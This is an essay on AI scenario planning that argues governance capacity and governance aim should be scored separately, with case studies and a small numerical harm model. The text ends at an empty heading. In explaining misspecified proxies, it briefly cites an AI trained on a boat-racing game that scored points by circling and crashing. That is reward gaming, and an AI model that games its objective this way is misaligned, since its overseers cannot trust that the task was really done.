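# Separating governance capacity from governance aim in AI scenarios

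## Scenario axes and the weak-to-strong governance scale

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting stories about the future, published together so that readers can compare them. Shell writes them about energy, and governments and research groups now write them about artificial intelligence (AI). A set about AI has to describe governance, meaning who makes rules for the people who build and use AI and what effects those rules have. Scenario builders often represent governance on a single scale from "weak" to "strong".

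The weak-to-strong governance scale merges two variables, an authority's ability to make rules and get people to follow them, and what the rules are for, including whether they address the danger the reader has in mind. An authority can enforce a rule very well even if the rule doesn't address its intended problem, and the scale has no place for such an authority. This point concerns scenario design and leaves open whether governments should regulate AI more or less.

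### What a scenario set is for

A forecaster estimates what will happen, while a scenario writer describes several things that could happen, usually without giving odds. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), explains the difference through forecasting models, most of which project past trends forward. A user can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but all of them assume that the system keeps working in the same way, which may stop being true over a longer period. Scenario work starts from the possibility that the system itself changes.

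AI is hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points to a survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and changed their answers with the wording of the question. It also cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where predictions about AI progress only narrowly beat chance. An analysis of a different set of AI questions rated the forecasters more favorably, but also found AI questions harder than most. The group wants to use scenarios to guide forecasting, not replace it. A strategy will usually work in some futures and fail in others, so comparing those futures can show planners which questions are worth forecasting.

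GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British government's current set, describes five scenarios without assigning them likelihoods. Officials use them to stress-test policies by supposing that one scenario has come true and asking how a policy would fare. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government because a scenario that already included the government's response could not be used to test it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also calls its AI scenarios "not predictive" and built them for decision-makers.

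A set of scenarios can thus be useful even if none of them comes true, but it is less useful if it leaves out a future that its readers needed to consider.

### From a list of drivers to four stories

In the toolkit GO-Science sets out the classic procedure, and a companion worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), gives a timetable for the workshop. The steps are roughly these:

1. Participants list drivers, meaning trends that are likely to shape the policy area. They phrase each one with its direction, so that "Sustained economic growth in China" is better than "The Economy".
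2. They place each driver on a chart of importance against certainty. Drivers that are important and fairly certain call for action now. Drivers that are important and hard to predict are the *critical uncertainties*.
3. They turn each critical uncertainty (GO-Science recommends at least ten) into a *scenario axis*, a line between two contrasting end states. They sort the axes into two independent categories, for instance technological and social, and vote for one axis in each.
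4. They cross the two winners. This gives a *two-by-two grid*, and the participants write a story about work, politics and daily life in each of its four quadrants, then name it.

Other methods handle more than two axes, morphological analysis among them, but a group can finish the grid in an afternoon.

GO-Science also has rules that end states should be extremes, "not necessarily positive or negative", and that nobody should give a pleasant name to the scenario they prefer. These rules are harder to follow than they look, partly because the exercise moves quickly. The worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for making and choosing the axes and 15 minutes for each quadrant. With so little time, participants base each story largely on the quadrant's two labels.

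An axis label also often combines more than one variable. In the worksheet's sample grid on a pandemic, one axis runs from a short pandemic with decisive responses, fast vaccine development and no recurrence to a long one with disorganised responses, slow vaccine development and recurrence. The length of a pandemic and the quality of the response are surely related but distinct, and the axis has no place for a long pandemic that governments handle well.

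A teaching example from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) crosses social cohesion with the speed of technology adoption. High cohesion and fast adoption produce "a thriving, inclusive digital society", while low cohesion and slow adoption produce a "divided, innovation-starved world". The writer added "thriving", which is not part of the meaning of "fast".

GO-Science's 2023 AI scenarios treated job losses as part of how widely people adopt AI. After peer review, GO-Science made labour displacement a separate uncertainty in its 2026 scenarios, so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Scenarios should separate governance capacity from governance aim in the same way.

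### An invented grid

Suppose that a team crosses the speed of AI progress, which CFG also uses as an axis for its scenarios, with the strength of AI governance. The team worries most about criminals who use AI to attack power and water systems. By the end of the afternoon its grid might look like this:

| | Weak governance | Strong governance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Developers ignore the few rules there are. Attackers with capable AI agents black out two cities in one winter. | A well-staffed authority licenses and inspects developers. AI does most office work, and blackouts are rare. |
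| Slow progress | Nobody enforces much, but the attackers' tools are modest. Attacks are frequent and small. | The authority has little to do. Attacks are rare, and firms grumble about paperwork. |

The axis label refers only to strength, but the team made blackouts rare in the right-hand column's stories because "strong governance" sounded like governance that works. The stories are plausible enough, and a reader of that column will conclude that strong governance makes blackouts rare.

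A different story also fits the quadrant with fast progress and strong governance. The authority has two thousand inspectors and the power to shut a company down. Its main rule is that every AI product must label what it generates. Nearly all companies comply, but the attackers run models that they have downloaded and altered, and they label nothing. The blackouts are as bad as they would be under weak governance.

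### Three meanings of "strong"

A reader of that grid can take "strong" to mean that people obey the rules, that there are many rules, or that the rules reduce the danger. With a *single governance scale*, one axis from weak to strong that does not distinguish capacity from aim, the reader can switch between these meanings without noticing. This can mislead the reader because obedience, the number of rules and the protection they give often do not rise and fall together.

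How well people obey a rule is a poor guide to what the rule achieves. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which is behaviour that conforms to a rule, from effectiveness, which is the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the catch the industry wanted, so compliance was very high but the treaties changed almost nothing. Speed limits on American freeways seem to slow traffic even though most drivers exceed them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, though most of these were visitors from other states.

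Raustiala defined effectiveness modestly, as a change in behaviour, because it is often impossible to tell what solved a complicated problem. "The rules reduce the danger" is a stronger claim, since a rule can change what people do without reducing the harm.

The number of rules is a separate matter. In *The more the better?*, Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020) measured the stock of environmental rules in 13 West European countries from 1980 to 2010. They recorded which of a dozen kinds of instrument (bans, standards, taxes and so on) each country applied to each of 48 targets, such as ozone or the lead in petrol. In general, more rules improved environmental quality only where administrative capacity also grew. Limberg and colleagues suggest that overloaded officials ignore some rules, or check the ones that are easy to check. A country can therefore have many rules but patchy enforcement.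 The study is less informative about badly aimed rules, because the researchers pooled all the environmental rules without assessing which were well designed.

If a regime is either strong or not in each of the three senses, there are eight possible regimes. The single scale includes only two of them, the regime that is strong in all three senses and the one that is strong in none.

Discussion in a workshop may not clear this up. In *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (2006), van 't Klooster and van Asselt describe two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. Three interpretations of the axes existed side by side there, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation", even though practitioners often recommend axes as a way to align different perspectives. The disagreement was about the purpose of the axes, so it is only indirect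 evidence about labels. Still, if professionals can share an axis while disagreeing about its purpose, they can presumably share the word "strong" while disagreeing about its meaning.

### Capacity, aim and reference harm

Four terms help to keep the meanings apart.

- *Governance capacity* is the ability of an authority to make rules, enforce them and get what it orders done, whatever the orders are for. It is close to what the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the strength of a state, as opposed to its scope.
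- *Governance aim* is what the authority directs that ability at: the goal, the thing it regulates, the measure it writes into the rule and the people it serves.
- The *reference harm* is the harm that scenario builders name in advance, and against which they judge a regime's aim. Without it, a critic could call almost any regime misaimed by choosing the harm afterwards.
- A *capable but misaimed regime* enforces its rules well while the reference harm goes largely unaddressed or grows.

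High compliance does not necessarily indicate high governance capacity. Compliance with the whaling quotas was very high, but it took hardly any capacity to achieve because the quotas required the industry to give up so little.

Mexico City needed governance capacity to enforce its driving ban. Since November 1989 the city has barred most cars from the road one weekday a week, with the day set by the last digit of the licence plate. *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis 2017) describes compliance as "near universal". The police enforce the ban vigorously, and offenders pay a heavy fine and lose the car for 48 hours. Bribery is a poor way to avoid the penalty, because a driver may have to pay several officers on one short trip.

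In July 2008 the city extended the ban to Saturdays, chiefly to clean the air. An earlier analysis predicted that Saturday vehicle emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and large particulates would fall by 16 or 17%. Davis compared hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations before and after the change, and used earlier years to control for season and weather. Across eight pollutants the average effect was very close to zero. Carbon monoxide fell by 2.8%, and no other pollutant showed a clear drop.

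Drivers had obeyed the rule but kept travelling by car. Davis found no move to buses, light rail or the subway, and the evidence suggests that people got lifts from other drivers or took taxis. Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, found no evidence that the original weekday ban had made the air cleaner either. The study did find more vehicles in circulation, because people had bought additional cars so that they could drive every day.

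The city's goal was sound, but it regulated the use of cars with particular plates on particular days, while the harm comes from the total emissions of all vehicles. The regime is capable but misaimed when air pollution is the reference harm. Whether this also holds for traffic congestion is unclear, since the city had no continuous traffic monitoring and Davis could not examine congestion directly.

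### What a policy test misses

The gap causes problems when officials use the scenarios. GO-Science recommends a stress test in which officials divide into groups, one for each scenario. Each group decides whether a policy option would be robust, redundant or in need of modification in its scenario. Options that work well in every scenario can go forward.

Suppose the team with the invented grid tests two options. One doubles the number of inspectors. The other requires the authority to publish the number of attacks on power and water systems each year, next to its compliance figures, and to review its rules if attacks rise.

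| Policy option | Weak governance | Strong governance, as the team wrote it | Capable but misaimed regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the inspectors | Robust: the authority lacks inspectors | Redundant: developers already comply | Needs modification: more people check labels, and the attacks go on |
| Publish attack figures and review the rules | Needs modification: nobody can act on the figures | Redundant: attacks are already rare | Robust: the figures expose the mismatch |

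A team that considers only the weak and strong futures would probably fund the inspectors and drop the review, because the review looks unworkable in the weak future and pointless in the strong one. Under the misaimed regime, the review is worth more than the inspectors. Real options will rarely sort so neatly, but a team using only those two futures will generally undervalue measures that check whether enforcement is doing any good, because they look useful in neither future, while added enforcement looks useful in the weak one.

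The groups also can't fill the gap during the test, because GO-Science tells facilitators to hold each group to the logic of its scenario and not to let it change the scenario to make a policy work better. This sensible rule means that the set must include a competent authority pursuing the wrong aim before the test begins, or no policy will be tested against that case.

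## What governance capacity and governance aim each consist of

### Strength and scope

In *The Missing Dimension of Stateness*, Fukuyama (2004) observed that people use the "strength" of a state to mean two different things. He keeps the word *strength* for a state's ability to plan and carry out policies and enforce its laws, and uses *scope* for the range of functions and goals it takes on. A government that owns the railways, the steelworks and the phone company has a wide scope even if it runs them badly.

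Fukuyama plots states on two axes, strength and scope, which gives four quadrants. The United States has strong institutions and a fairly narrow scope, the combination economists tend to think is best for growth. France and Japan also have strong institutions but take on more. Turkey and Brazil attempt a great deal with weaker institutions, and this combination has the worst economic record. The last quadrant holds states that attempt little and do it badly. The placements are rough, because a state can be good at one function and bad at another.

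Strength and scope can also change separately. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian state dropped functions and lost much of its ability to perform those it kept. New Zealand also dropped functions, starting in the 1980s, but it strengthened the agencies that remained. A single scale from "small state" to "big state" would show the same change in both countries.

Scope measures how much a state attempts, while aim concerns whether any of it bears on the reference harm. The authority in the invented grid could widen its scope by licensing data centres, auditing chatbots and certifying engineers, and still do nothing about attackers who alter models they have downloaded. Another authority might prevent more blackouts with a single rule that makes power companies keep their control systems off the internet. Fukuyama's matrix would put the first authority in the strong, wide quadrant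 and the second in the strong, narrow one, but these positions don't show which authority prevents more blackouts.

### Measuring capacity apart from results

Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, defines governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. Governance in this sense is about how well agents, such as officials, carry out the wishes of their principals (the people entitled to give them orders), whatever those wishes are.

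Fukuyama left democracy out of his definition of governance because he wanted to find out whether democracy improves governance, and evidence could not settle that question if democracy were part of the definition. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a team defines strong governance as governance that keeps blackouts rare, its scenarios cannot help anyone examine whether strong governance keeps blackouts rare. *What Is Quality of Government?* (Rothstein and Teorell, 2008) similarly criticizes economists who define good governance as whatever promotes growth. Under that definition, one would have to measure growth before knowing whether governance was good, and the claim that good governance promotes growth would be true by definition.

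Fukuyama discusses four ways to measure the quality of a government. *Procedural measures* record how an agency works, for instance whether it hires on merit and gives each office a defined task. These measures usually follow the sociologist Max Weber's description of modern bureaucracy. An agency can fit that description and still get very little done, because the description doesn't include the power to enforce anything.

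*Capacity measures* record resources and skill. Researchers most often use tax collection, because every state has to do it and it takes some ability, especially when the tax falls on income or wealth. But the United States raised much more tax during the two World Wars than in peacetime, so its lower peacetime level partly reflects an aim (how large a government Americans want) rather than a lack of capacity. Governments can also waste revenue, or get it from oil without taxing anyone. Fukuyama would therefore also measure how well educated and professional officials are, ideally agency by agency. Researchers in Brazil rated more than 300 federal agencies separately, because a national average would hide the country's "islands of excellence".

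*Autonomy measures* concern the orders an agency receives. An agency is more autonomous when its orders are fewer and more general. Fukuyama expects the worst performance at the two extremes. Officials micromanaged by politicians cannot use their judgment, while officials who take no orders may start to choose the goals themselves, as the German military did in foreign policy before the First World War and the Japanese military did before the Second. The best level of autonomy depends on capacity, since skilled professionals use discretion better than political appointees do. It can also differ between agencies in the same country. In India, Fukuyama would put stricter rules on the agency that auctions radio spectrum, which had just been through a scandal, and free Hyderabad's water authority from some of its conflicting political orders.

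*Output measures* record results such as literacy, health or crime. Fukuyama rejects them, mainly because results depend on much besides the government. The Coleman Report of the 1960s found that American pupils' family and friends mattered far more to their education than anything the public sector put in. Two equally able regulators can also get different results if one faces a society better organised to resist. Results are also hard to measure, and they leave out the methods used. A police state, for example, may reduce street crime by torturing suspects. Fukuyama would rather use a state's quality to explain results than infer its quality from them.

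The number of blackouts in an AI scenario is an output measure. Blackouts might be rare because the authority is good at its job, because power companies have bought better equipment, or because attackers have found easier targets. They might be frequent even if everything the authority orders gets done. A scenario writer who wants to show capacity should therefore describe the authority's staff, skills and budget, and what happens when it orders something expensive.

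A list of laws also doesn't show how well a government implements them. *An ends-means approach to looking at governance* (Andrews, 2014) cites Global Integrity's scores for anti-corruption systems. Uganda scored 99 out of 100 for its laws but only about 49 for their implementation. Italy scored lower than Uganda for its laws, in the low 80s, but higher for their implementation, in the mid 70s.

### The efficient camp guard

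The political scientist Bo Rothstein objected that execution is not so easy to separate from ends. As Fukuyama reports the problem, it is not clear that a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Nine other scholars replied to Fukuyama's commentary on the blog of the journal that published it. Voeten (2013), in *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance*, found two common complaints in their replies: that Fukuyama neglected governance by private actors, and that he did not start from an account of good governance. The first complaint is easy to accommodate, since a company or a standards body can have governance capacity too, but the second is harder to accommodate.

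Rothstein proposed judging governments by their impartiality. He and Teorell define this as officials applying a law or policy without considering anything about the citizen or the case that the law or policy did not specify beforehand. This does not solve the problem of the guards. Fukuyama points out in a footnote that a guard who kills everyone he has orders to kill is more impartial than one who spares some prisoners for money. Rothstein and Teorell had already recognized a similar difficulty. They leave the content of policy out of their definition, but they add that a state with "apartheid type" laws cannot have a high quality of government, however impartially its officials apply them, because such laws conflict with political equality. So they too exclude certain ends, through a condition on who has access to power.

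Fukuyama replied, in part, that once governance is judged by its ends, it is hard to know where to stop. For example, the US military might count as a low-quality organisation because it invaded Iraq. He also wanted measures that work for both dictatorships and democracies, and he thought an extreme case should not distract from education, health and public safety, which nearly all governments want to provide. This last point is weaker for AI, because people disagree about which dangers governments should deal with at all.

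Rothstein is surely right that an efficient camp is not good government, but that is a reason to stop calling capacity "good", not to merge it with aim. Efficient guards are worse than corrupt ones because they are more capable, and a low governance score for the camp would hide this.

Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022) describes a study of the same period by the economist Leander Heldring, who compared German municipalities on either side of former Prussian borders, no more than 100 kilometres apart. The formerly Prussian ones had inherited better-organised administrations. They had higher fiscal capacity, measured by the tax raised per head and the share of it spent on administration, and they collected rubbish more effectively. Rubbish collection is an output measure, a kind that Fukuyama distrusts.

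Under the Weimar Republic, when national policy was to protect Jewish citizens, these municipalities kept attacks on them at zero. After the Nazis took power in 1933, the same municipalities were about five percentage points more effective at deporting their Jewish residents, or roughly 6,000 additional deportations across Germany. Local officials identified who was Jewish, kept track of where they lived and made sure they were there when the trains arrived. The organisation of local government mattered much more than the local strength of the Nazi party.

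A single score for the quality of these governments would have to fall sharply in 1933, even though they kept carrying out national policy just as efficiently. With separate scores for capacity and aim, capacity stays high while the aim reverses. Heldring cautions that the finding may not hold in every country, because strong legal frameworks and political competition can stop politicians from using officials for such ends.

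Fukuyama admits that principals can set "self-undermining tasks" for their agents, which is a bigger problem for the separation than the camp guards are. His discussion of conflicting orders includes some likely examples. Governments often tell state-owned utilities to recover their costs, serve the poor and charge businesses efficient prices at the same time. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could be profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve rural communities with few passengers. Someone who saw only Amtrak's accounts might conclude that its managers were incompetent. A scenario with a failing AI authority should therefore specify whether the authority lacks inspectors or has received incompatible orders, because more inspectors would help only in the first case.

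### Policy preferences inside a quality score

Published data can also mix capacity and aim. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are among the most widely used measures of governance. According to the current methodology paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), they combine 35 data sources into scores for more than 200 economies on six dimensions, including government effectiveness and regulatory quality. Fukuyama, following Rothstein, argues that the indicators build in policy preferences, such as one for less regulation. If so, a government could score lower for having many rules, even if it enforces them well.

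Rothstein and Teorell quote the definition behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which includes "the capacity of the government to effectively formulate and implement sound policies". This would be close to governance capacity without the word "sound", which requires somebody to decide which policies are sound before scoring the capacity to implement them. Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, rejected 11 critiques from four papers as either conceptually incorrect or empirically unsubstantiated in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (2007). They may well be right that nobody had shown a large bias in the numbers, but better data would not remove the problem with "sound", because it is in the definition.

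Fukuyama describes a preference for fewer rules. A scale of AI governance on which "strong" suggests both many rules and few disasters has the opposite preference built in, and is as faulty as a scale that favours fewer rules.

Composite scores can also hide differences between the things they combine. Andrews gives the example of the indicators' "rule of law" dimension, on which South Africa scored 0.08 and China −0.49. South Africa is better than China at protecting firms from expropriation but worse at controlling crime, so the ranking is about right for an investor but the wrong way round for somebody who wants to walk home safely. Andrews also found that scores for government effectiveness in 2012 had a correlation of 0.75 with national income per person in 1990, and asks whether the scores simply measure wealth. They might, but the correlation could also arise because rich countries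 have more effective governments.

Unlike Fukuyama, Andrews thinks that one should first ask what governments achieve for their citizens and only then how they achieve it. He lists 35 ends, such as safe roads and children who learn at school, and 35 means, such as skilled staff and bills paid on time, in two separate tables and never adds them up. Fukuyama would exclude most of the ends from the definition of governance, but both men separate ends from means. Andrews also acknowledges that choosing the ends is a normative exercise and expects "far reaching disagreement" about his choices.

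### The four parts of aim

Rothstein and Teorell quote Anwar Shah, a World Bank economist, on the difference between public managers "doing the right things" and "doing them right". Doing things right is roughly capacity. "Doing the right things" is too coarse a description of aim, because an authority can pursue the wrong goal, regulate the wrong object, write the wrong proxy into the rule or serve the wrong people.

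The *goal* is what the authority wants to bring about, and it is often less obvious than the rule. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. Its purpose might be to protect pedestrians, keep the air clean or keep the park quiet, and nobody can tell whether the rule works without knowing which. An authority's goal may also have little to do with the reference harm. For example, an authority could be very good at helping domestic AI companies grow without reducing attacks on power systems.

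The *object* is what the rules apply to. In AI, an authority can regulate developers, for example by making companies document their safety tests. It can also regulate models by requiring a test before release, or uses by restricting automated decisions in hiring and lending. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes more simply between using AI within a country and developing ever more capable systems worldwide. The latter covers both developers and models. Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, considers regulating use feasible and already under way, as in the European Union's AI Act.

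Koonin thinks the development of AI is much harder to control than its use. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can copy them in seconds. A data centre that trains a large model also looks much like one that forecasts the weather when seen from outside. Treating "regulating AI" as a single project therefore makes development look easier to control than it is, because it groups development with use, which can feasibly be controlled. Koonin mentions a less pessimistic view from the historian Niall Ferguson, who favours a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

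Suppose the reference harm is an attack that uses a model trained abroad. A regime that polices hiring software flawlessly has the wrong object for that harm and does nothing about it. But if the authority changed its object to foreign developers, it would probably enforce very little, because its capacity depends partly on what it tries to regulate, just as Brazil's depends on the agency. This limits how cleanly anyone can separate capacity from aim. A scenario team can deal with this by stating whom or what the capacity covers, such as "companies that operate in this country", so that readers don't mistake a change of object for a sudden loss of capacity.

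The *proxy* is something officials can check that the rule uses as a stand-in for its goal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an idea from AI research to explain how proxies fail. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course. The system got more points by driving in tight circles and crashing into other boats. Similarly, a law is misspecified when it "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics".

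A proxy can cover too much or too little. Hart's rule covers too much if it is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also bans electric cars, and too little if it is meant to stop loud music, because people can carry speakers. Some misfit is normal and worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". Lawmakers who choose a crude proxy give up some accuracy of aim for easier enforcement, which may make the authority look more capable.

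A law can fail entirely when it doesn't fit the technology people end up using. In 1992 the US Congress made manufacturers of digital music recorders pay royalties. It expected digital audio tape to become a household standard, and its definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded music on a computer's hard drive. The tape never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a court found that the law did not apply to the device, and the law was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

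A proxy can also become less useful as technology improves. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers so that hostile countries could not use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Because ordinary computers kept getting faster, the government raised the limit from 195 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1996 and 85,000 by the end of 2000. By the late 1990s buyers could also link many ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Even if customs officers had stopped every machine above the limit, buyers could still have obtained that computing power. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

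AI rules have relied on a similar proxy. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025, as Koonin notes, but any law with such a threshold would face the same difficulty. Computing gets cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to reach 93% accuracy on a standard image test fell from $1,000 to $5.

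A fixed threshold will therefore eventually cover both too much and too little, even if the authority keeps all its staff and powers. In a scenario that runs over several years, a regime that starts well aimed can become badly aimed without any politician changing course.

The *beneficiaries* are the people the regime serves. The whaling quotas, for example, suited the whalers. Rothstein and Teorell mention agencies "captured" by the interest groups they supervise, which people do not usually call corruption. An AI licensing office could work quickly and honestly and still mainly protect established developers from new competitors.

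Impartial enforcement does not reveal whom a regime serves. Rothstein and Teorell use the example of a government that cuts pensions to pay for more support for families with children. They argue that there may be good reasons for this, but no impartial way to choose between pensioners and families. Once the government has chosen, officials can apply either policy impartially.

The table breaks three regimes down into these parts. The third is the invented labelling rule from the fast-progress scenario.

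| | Mexico City's driving ban | US supercomputer controls, late 1990s | Invented AI labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference harm | Air pollution | Hostile states design nuclear weapons | Attacks on power and water systems |
| Goal | Cleaner air | Keep powerful computing from those states | Let people recognise AI output |
| Object | Cars with certain plates on certain days | Exports of computers | AI products |
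| Proxy | Last digit of the plate | Theoretical speed of one machine | Presence of a label |
| Beneficiaries | Residents | People in the United States | People who see or hear AI output |
| Main fault | Object: drivers find other cars to travel in | Proxy: clusters of slower machines do the same work | Goal: recognising AI output does not stop attacks |

The right fix depends on what went wrong. A better measure of computing power might have repaired the export controls for a while, but defining a label better would not make blackouts rarer.

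### Who decides that a regime is misaimed

Someone still has to choose the harm in the first row of the table. Rothstein and Teorell are wary of experts who make such choices for everyone else. They argue that if international organisations define which policies are "sound", political parties and voters have little left to decide, and they call this the "Platonian–Leninist" risk. A scenario team creates a smaller version of the same risk. When a dozen people in a workshop call a regime misaimed, officials who read the scenario may mistake the group's preference for a finding.

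A governance regime can be misaimed only with respect to a particular harm. If that reference harm is stated in advance, people with quite different worries can agree on the regime's score for aim.

Suppose two readers consider the scenario with the labelling rule, and political campaigns obey the rule too. One reader worries most that voters will mistake AI-made campaign videos for real footage. The regime is well aimed at that harm, since voters can now see which videos are artificial. The other reader worries about blackouts, which the regime is not aimed at. Both readers are right, and both can agree that the authority has high capacity. If they had to use a single governance scale, the first would probably call the regime strong and the second would call it weak, and they would seem to disagree about the facts.

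The team also needs to score aim independently of how well the authority enforces its rules. It can assume everyone obeys the rules and ask whether the reference harm would then fall. The answer has to account for people substituting something else for what a rule forbids, as Mexico City's drivers did. How much harm a given mix of capacity and aim produces is a separate question.

A reference harm must be specific to be useful. If the harm is "damage to society from AI", almost any regime will reduce some of it and so count as well aimed. The team can check a regime against a more specific harm, such as "attacks that cut power to a city for more than a day, up to 2035".

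A team can take the reference harm from the law itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers write the purpose of a rule into its text, mainly to guide courts and officials. A regime that falls short of its stated purpose fails on its own terms, as Mexico City's Saturday ban did. The labelling authority, however, never promised to prevent blackouts. Calling it misaimed with respect to blackouts therefore doesn't criticize the authority, but it does warn a government that relies on the authority for protection.

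Even a team that states which harm it has chosen will tend to choose what its own members fear, and it will leave out harms that none of them has thought of. Scoring each regime against two or three harms helps somewhat but makes the scenario set more complicated. Andrews can report on 35 ends because he doesn't have to write a story about each combination.

People may also disagree about what counts as a harm. Koonin regards slower progress in cancer diagnosis, drug development and farming as a downside of restraining AI development. Someone who shares this view can choose delayed treatments as the reference harm. A strict licensing regime might then be well aimed when the reference harm is cyberattacks and misaimed when it is delayed treatments, though its capacity would be the same in both assessments.

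## How capacity and aim combine to raise or lower harm

### A model with two harms

After scoring capacity and aim separately, a scenario team still has to decide how much harm remains under each regime in its scenario. A small model with invented numbers can show how the two scores might combine.

Suppose that AI does two kinds of damage. If nobody governs it, the reference harm (say, blackouts) causes a loss of 80 a year, and a second harm (say, people mistaking AI output for real footage) causes a loss of 20. The authority's capacity, C, runs from 0, where nothing it orders gets done, to 1, where everything does. Its aim, w, is the share of its effort that goes to the reference harm. The rest goes to the second harm, and each harm shrinks in proportion to the capacity applied to it:

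Remaining loss = 80(1 − Cw) + 20(1 − C(1 − w))

With no capacity the loss is 100. Four regimes give these results:

| | Good aim (w = 0.9) | Bad aim (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| High capacity (C = 0.9) | 33.4 | 76.6 |
| Low capacity (C = 0.4) | 70.4 | 89.6 |

The regime with high capacity and bad aim cuts the second harm from 20 to 3.8 but the reference harm only from 80 to 72.8. This leaves a larger loss than the lower-capacity regime with good aim. A reader who ranked the two regimes on a single governance scale would get the order wrong.

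More capacity still lowers harm in both columns, because the formula simplifies to 100 − C(20 + 60w) and the term in brackets is positive whatever the aim. In this version of the model, an authority never increases harm by enforcing its rules better, however badly it aims them.

The simpler formula also shows when merging the two variables matters little. The bracket runs from 20 to 80, so perfect aim is worth four times as much as the worst aim, and a regime with more than four times the capacity of another will always leave the smaller loss. Even the misaimed regime in the table would overtake the weaker one if it raised w from 0.1 to about 0.22. If the two harms were 50 each, aim would not affect the total.

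### When misdirected rules do damage

So far misdirected effort is merely wasted. Some critics of AI regulation fear something worse, which is that companies will take their safety staff off the serious danger to satisfy rules about a minor one. The model can include this as a side cost, sC(1 − w). The cost grows with capacity because companies only move staff for rules that they have to obey. The formula becomes:

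Remaining loss = 100 − C(20 + 60w − s(1 − w))

More capacity now does harm whenever the bracket is negative. This happens when s exceeds about 28.9 at w = 0.1, 100 at w = 0.5, and 740 at w = 0.9, so the side cost is mainly a problem for badly aimed regimes.

With s at 40, the strong misaimed regime scores 109, which is worse than no governance. The weak misaimed regime scores 104, so a misaimed regime now does less harm if it is weak. The two well-aimed regimes hardly change, scoring 37 and 72. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether to give a misaimed authority more inspectors, because one thinks s is 20 and the other thinks it is 40.

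The starting loss of 100 already reflects the safety work that companies do voluntarily. If the side cost s consists only of displacing that work, it can't exceed the loss the work prevents. For example, if voluntary work prevents a loss of only 15, then s is at most 15, and extra capacity still helps slightly at w = 0.1. So people who think that companies' own safety work is effective should worry most about displacing it.

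### The argument that rules will be misdirected

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues, in effect, that w will be low and s high. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of short fictional stories about how this might happen. In the first, Alice works on a company's safety team and worries that a new model has dangerous capabilities nobody has explored. The regulator, an invented AI and ML Safety Administration, is holding up the model because it has become worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone knows the rules are out of date, since Congress passed them before the invention of an important technique. Alice's manager tells her he will fire her unless she works only on getting the approval.

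The regulator in this story has plenty of capacity. The company obeys it, so Alice has to stop looking for the danger. If the company could have ignored the regulator, she might have carried on.

1a3orn expects real cases to be far more common than the story suggests and only somewhat better hidden. One argument for this is a comparison with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Another is that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists. The second seems stronger, because a legislature can hardly pick the right safety work if specialists can't agree on it.

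In another story, a small laboratory wants computing time for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator refuses but approves large requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. One character explains that the agency has procedures rather than a goal because it was created by a coalition with incompatible goals. 1a3orn compares this with American environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable projects.

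Two other stories describe harms that don't depend on displaced safety work, so the limit on s doesn't apply to them. In one, an American ban drives research to countries that care less about safety. In the other, a licensing law removes the strongest open models and leaves a few companies in control of the economy. 1a3orn doesn't expect every story to come true, and some couldn't happen together.

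A commenter under *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual reply that supporters know regulation often misfires but think a world without it is in even more danger. They think voluntary safety work achieves little, which in the model would keep s small. The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that supporters have not thought much about how regulatory capture could make the danger worse. Both may be right, since a person can have good reasons to want regulation and still neglect its aim.

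In Alice's story, s may also be smaller than 1a3orn suggests. She had searched for two months and a colleague for one without finding anything, and the manager's boss was losing patience. The company might soon have moved her to other work even without a regulator. It could also have hired someone else to handle the approval. s depends partly on whether compliance and safety research compete for the same people. Researchers could study this by recording how safety teams spend their time before and after a rule takes effect.

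### A rule that everyone obeys and that lowers safety

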